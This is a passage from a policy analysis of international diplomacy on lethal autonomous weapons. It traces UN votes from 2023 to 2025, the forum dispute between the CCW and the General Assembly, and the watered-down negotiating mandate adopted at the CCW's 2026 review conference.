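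Some supporters of the resolution also distanced themselves from the Secretary-General's target. Poland abstained on the paragraph about the New Agenda for Peace. South Korea's delegate warned after the vote that an "arbitrary deadline would not be helpful".

### Why the majority shrank in December

The General Assembly adopted most of the First Committee's texts on 4 December 2023. It postponed six, including L.56, so that its budget committee could examine their costs, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*. The Assembly adopted L.56 as resolution 78/241 on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

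The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that the loss of 12 votes was mostly due to absences rather than falling support. Thirteen states that had voted yes in November did not vote in December, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone, which had both signed the 2022 statement. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, voted yes in December. Only Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, while Niger moved from no to abstention.

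Other resolutions adopted that day also lost votes, evidently because it was the Friday before Christmas. A text on helping the victims of nuclear testing fell from 171 votes in favour to 161, and a Russian one on weapons in outer space fell from 122 to 110. By contrast, the resolution on the landmine treaty, which the Assembly had taken up on 4 December, gained nine votes.

### Would a second forum weaken the CCW?

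The opponents mainly objected to the venue. Russia's delegate, Mr. Belousov, called the expert group "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it by moving the subject to the UN. He said that all the states that develop these weapons took part in the group and that its consensus rule balanced humanitarian concerns against defence interests. India considered parallel mandates a "duplication of efforts and resources". China expected a new discussion in the General Assembly to have a "negative impact" on the existing one, and Israel warned against a parallel forum.

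These four governments wanted different things from Geneva. Russia opposed any treaty and argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Israel considered existing IHL sufficient. China said it would support negotiations on a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons once states had agreed on definitions and conditions were right. China, Israel and India all complained that the draft blurred the distinction between autonomous weapons and *lethal* autonomous weapons. The complaint was fair, since the text has "lethal" in its title but drops the word in several paragraphs.

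Supporters replied that more states needed a say. The Indonesian delegate called the resolution a crucial step towards a dialogue that included countries outside the CCW. Argentina also wanted to hear from states that do not usually take part in the Geneva talks, and hoped the resolution would give the talks new impetus. Brazil thought the expert group might benefit from "fresher views" from a wider audience. This argument had some merit, since more than a third of UN members were outside the CCW. But none of the three countries wanted to abandon the Geneva talks. Argentina still hoped for a CCW protocol, and Brazil pointed out that observer states and campaigners could already play an active part in the expert group.

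The United States voted yes, though opponents could have endorsed most of its speech. Its delegate, Ms. Storsve, called the CCW "uniquely appropriate", said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and rejected "the creation of a parallel process". She supported the resolution because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the expert group's work in Geneva. Australia gave almost the same explanation. Israel held similar views to the United States on the proper forum but voted differently because it worried about what might follow the report.

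The resolution's text supported the American reading better than the Russian one. It created no negotiating body, and its first operative paragraph singled out the expert group as the place to work. But Russia was right that many supporters wanted to go further. Article 36 had openly proposed negotiations outside the CCW or under a UN mandate, and Human Rights Watch (2024) responded to the adoption by urging the states that had voted yes to promote treaty negotiations. An annual agenda item would give those states a chance to do so every year.

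But Russia's own conduct undercut the claim that Geneva was working well. The CCW parties met again on 15–17 November 2023, two weeks after the committee's vote. Russia rejected every proposal the chair made during a full day of debate, and the parties had to hold the whole meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. They discussed the expert group's next mandate only behind closed doors. The group continued, so the vote in New York had not ended the Geneva talks. The consensus rule remained a bigger obstacle to the talks than a report by the Secretary-General.

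### How much did the statement contribute?

Austria led both the joint statement and the resolution in the same committee, and reused some of the statement's wording in the resolution. No signatory voted against the resolution or abstained on it as a whole in either vote. In a speech at the UN, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) credited the combination of regional meetings and joint statements with moving the subject beyond the CCW.

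Judging by the vote, the statement seems to have played a smaller role. At least 96 of the 164 yes votes in November 2023 came from states that had not joined it. Many of these states belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose CCW members had wanted a treaty before Kmentt delivered the statement. A resolution as mild as L.56 would therefore very likely have won a majority in 2022 too. The resolution mentions four conferences, the Human Rights Council's resolution and the New Agenda for Peace, but not the joint statement. None of the delegates who explained their votes on 1 November mentioned the statement either.

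The statement probably mattered more for the votes of the United States, the United Kingdom, France and their allies. In 2022 they had already accepted that all UN members should take up the subject, in language that Austria could now reuse, so a vote against L.56 would have been awkward to explain. This is an inference from the two texts, since the American delegate cited only the report's usefulness to explain her vote. The Geneva talks also helped, because the experts' modest success in May allowed Austria to praise their "significant progress" and so reassure governments that wanted to keep the subject there.

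The Belén Communiqué and the Secretary-General's appeal increased the pressure to act in 2023, but both called for a treaty, and Austria kept that demand out of resolution 78/241. Austria chose the joint statement's broad and cautious approach over the communiqué's more ambitious one. That choice shows the statement's influence on the resolution more clearly than the list of 70 states does.

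## Did the agreement of 2022 hold when states had to decide on binding rules?

Most of the 70 signatories kept supporting Austria's resolutions after 2023, but the United States voted against the 2025 resolution. A year later, in Geneva, it opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules that nearly 100 countries wanted. By 2026, states had to decide what legal form the rules should take, a question the joint statement had avoided.

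### Three more resolutions

In 2024 the Secretary-General published the report ordered by resolution 78/241, with the views of governments and outside groups. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, which called for informal talks in New York in 2025 between member states and non-governmental organisations, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described the talks as a new forum under UN auspices and argued that the record number of yes votes should lead to a treaty.

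Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That was about half of the UN's members, and more than the 73 parties at the expert group's 2022 session. Austria had wanted this wider participation since the joint statement. But in its 2025 resolution the Assembly only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not order a second round, which Stop Killer Robots found disappointing.

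The 2025 resolution was more specific about the Geneva talks. The Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the "set of elements for an instrument" that the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, the two-tier approach that Austria had kept out of the 2023 text.

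| Vote | Result (for–against–abstained) |
|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 in favour |

The first figure comes from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and the last from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, both published by Stop Killer Robots. The full Assembly voted in December in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

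The majority barely changed in size, but fewer governments sponsored the text. Austria and 20 other states submitted the 2025 draft, as the UN General Assembly document shows, and ten more had joined them by the committee's vote. These 31 sponsors included no G7 country and only one NATO member, Belgium, whereas the whole G7 and 27 NATO countries had joined the 2022 joint statement. Sponsorship shows which governments were still prepared to lead, but it does not prove that the others had changed their minds, since many governments vote for resolutions they do not sponsor.

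### The American vote

Six states voted against the resolution in the Assembly in December 2025: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

The United States and Argentina both joined the 2022 statement. The United States also voted for the first resolution in 2023. Argentina went further by co-sponsoring a draft treaty protocol in 2022, and it still voted yes in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly roll call.

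America's allies Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had written the paper on voluntary principles with the United States in 2022, but unlike it, they neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The only other NATO members that voted against the resolution or abstained were Poland and Türkiye, neither of which had signed the 2022 joint statement. India, which had voted against the first resolution, did not oppose this one.

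The United States may have voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons less because of its wording than because the Trump administration was generally reluctant to support UN texts of this kind. The reference to "future negotiations" may have been the problem, but on the same day the United States also voted against a resolution on military artificial intelligence that only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The old objection about venue is a poor explanation, because the Assembly directed the work to Geneva and ordered no new meetings in New York, largely as the United States had wanted.

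The US vote against a resolution that encouraged further exchanges is hard to reconcile with the 2022 joint statement, whose signatories had committed themselves to stronger efforts on the subject. The resolution mentioned negotiations and the joint statement did not, which the United States could cite in its defense. But it could have abstained, or voted yes and explained its reservations, as it had in 2023.

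### Forty-two states ready to negotiate

The agreement faced another test in the expert group in September 2025, when 42 states delivered a joint statement calling on the group to begin negotiating an instrument based on its rolling text, the draft that delegations had been revising from session to session. They said they were ready to negotiate, Stop Killer Robots reported.

The 42 states were asking for what Austria had left out of the 2022 statement to keep its group together. At least 28 of the original 70 were not among them. Some of those may have been outside the CCW, but the drop is still large enough to suggest that many governments that could accept "rules and limits" in a speech hesitated to start writing them. The 42 also had not settled the hardest question, whether the rules should take the form of a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be one.

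The expert group finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

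### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the group's work. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and that states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegations held the whole week's talks informally, as they had in March 2022 and November 2023, when Russia had also raised objections. Rauf did not blame Russia alone, saying that many delegations saw the EU as "hypocritical" for speaking forcefully about Ukraine and much less about Gaza.

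Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Five of the seven states now leading the push for a treaty had joined the 2022 statement. Brazil and Panama had not, and their absence had been hard to explain. Belgium was again the group's only NATO member.

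Many more states than the seven supported binding rules. By the middle of the week, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, puts the number at around 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

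The CCW had 128 parties by then. If the campaign counted only parties, no more than 30 were missing from its total of 98, so most of the 2022 signatories that belong to the treaty were probably among the supporters. Many would then have moved beyond the joint statement, which had not called for binding rules. But backing a treaty in a speech is easier than joining a text that commits a government to negotiate, so the rise from 42 to 98 does not show that support doubled in 14 months.

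### How the mandate shrank

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Løvold openly supports a treaty, but he records the changes in the draft almost hour by hour. The conference started with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year.

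| Time | State of the draft |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Brackets around all the operative parts; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing IHL |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
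| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Two of the disputes that the treaty's supporters lost were over qualifications that the 2022 joint statement had also used. On Thursday, a heavily qualified sentence in the draft suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday, the draft provided for further rules "where appropriate". These qualifications had made the joint statement easier to sign, but in a negotiating mandate they worked against the treaty's supporters, who needed a commitment to make new rules.

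The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", the draft's last trace of the two-tier approach, disappeared in the final hours. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, still described the coming work in two-tier terms. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said it should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. The adopted wording does not oblige states to do either.

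### Who blocked it?

Løvold's account suggests that Russia and the United States played different parts, although his headline blames them equally. Both countries weakened the draft during the week. The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that also notes this opposition. By 2:00 on Saturday, the treaty's supporters had given up the guarantee that the outcome would be binding. After that, Løvold reports objections only from Russia, which reportedly would not accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

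This resembles the division of labour at the 2021 review conference, but fewer states now seem to resist a treaty. Press reports from 2026 name the United States, Russia and Israel as resisting one, but not France or the United Kingdom, which had insisted in 2022 on keeping the subject in Geneva. Their absence from these reports does not prove that either government wanted a treaty.

The United States did not clearly breach the joint statement by opposing a binding mandate. It had accepted "rules and limits", which a code of conduct would have satisfied. The signatories had never agreed to support a treaty.

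### An achievement or a watered-down mandate?

States now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to work on the instrument. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. In a press release that Ziegler reproduced, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and described it as a mandate to begin drafting.

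Campaigners were much less impressed. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" without a clear path to a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting off the problem for two more years. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told AFP that the outcome was "disappointing" because the technology was advancing quickly.

Both sides have a case. A two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument is progress from December 2021, when the United States objected even to the word "instrument" and that year's conference told the expert group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". But the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by 2026, and about three quarters of the CCW's parties appear to have been ready for a binding instrument. An unnamed diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post came closest to a fair judgement, saying that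 the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

The mandate does not exclude a treaty, but it repeats the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Nothing in the reports from Geneva suggests that either intends to give way. The campaigners are therefore more convincing about the likely result than about what the mandate allows.

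Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Rauf was more cautious. He told Deen that treaty supporters were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but that a new "Oslo Process", like the talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, would depend on what happens in 2027 and 2028 and on the political will of the pro-treaty majority. Austria could probably find enough states to start such a process. Bringing along its European partners from 2022 would be harder, because Belgium was the only NATO country among the seven states that proposed negotiations, and those seven wanted to negotiate inside the CCW.
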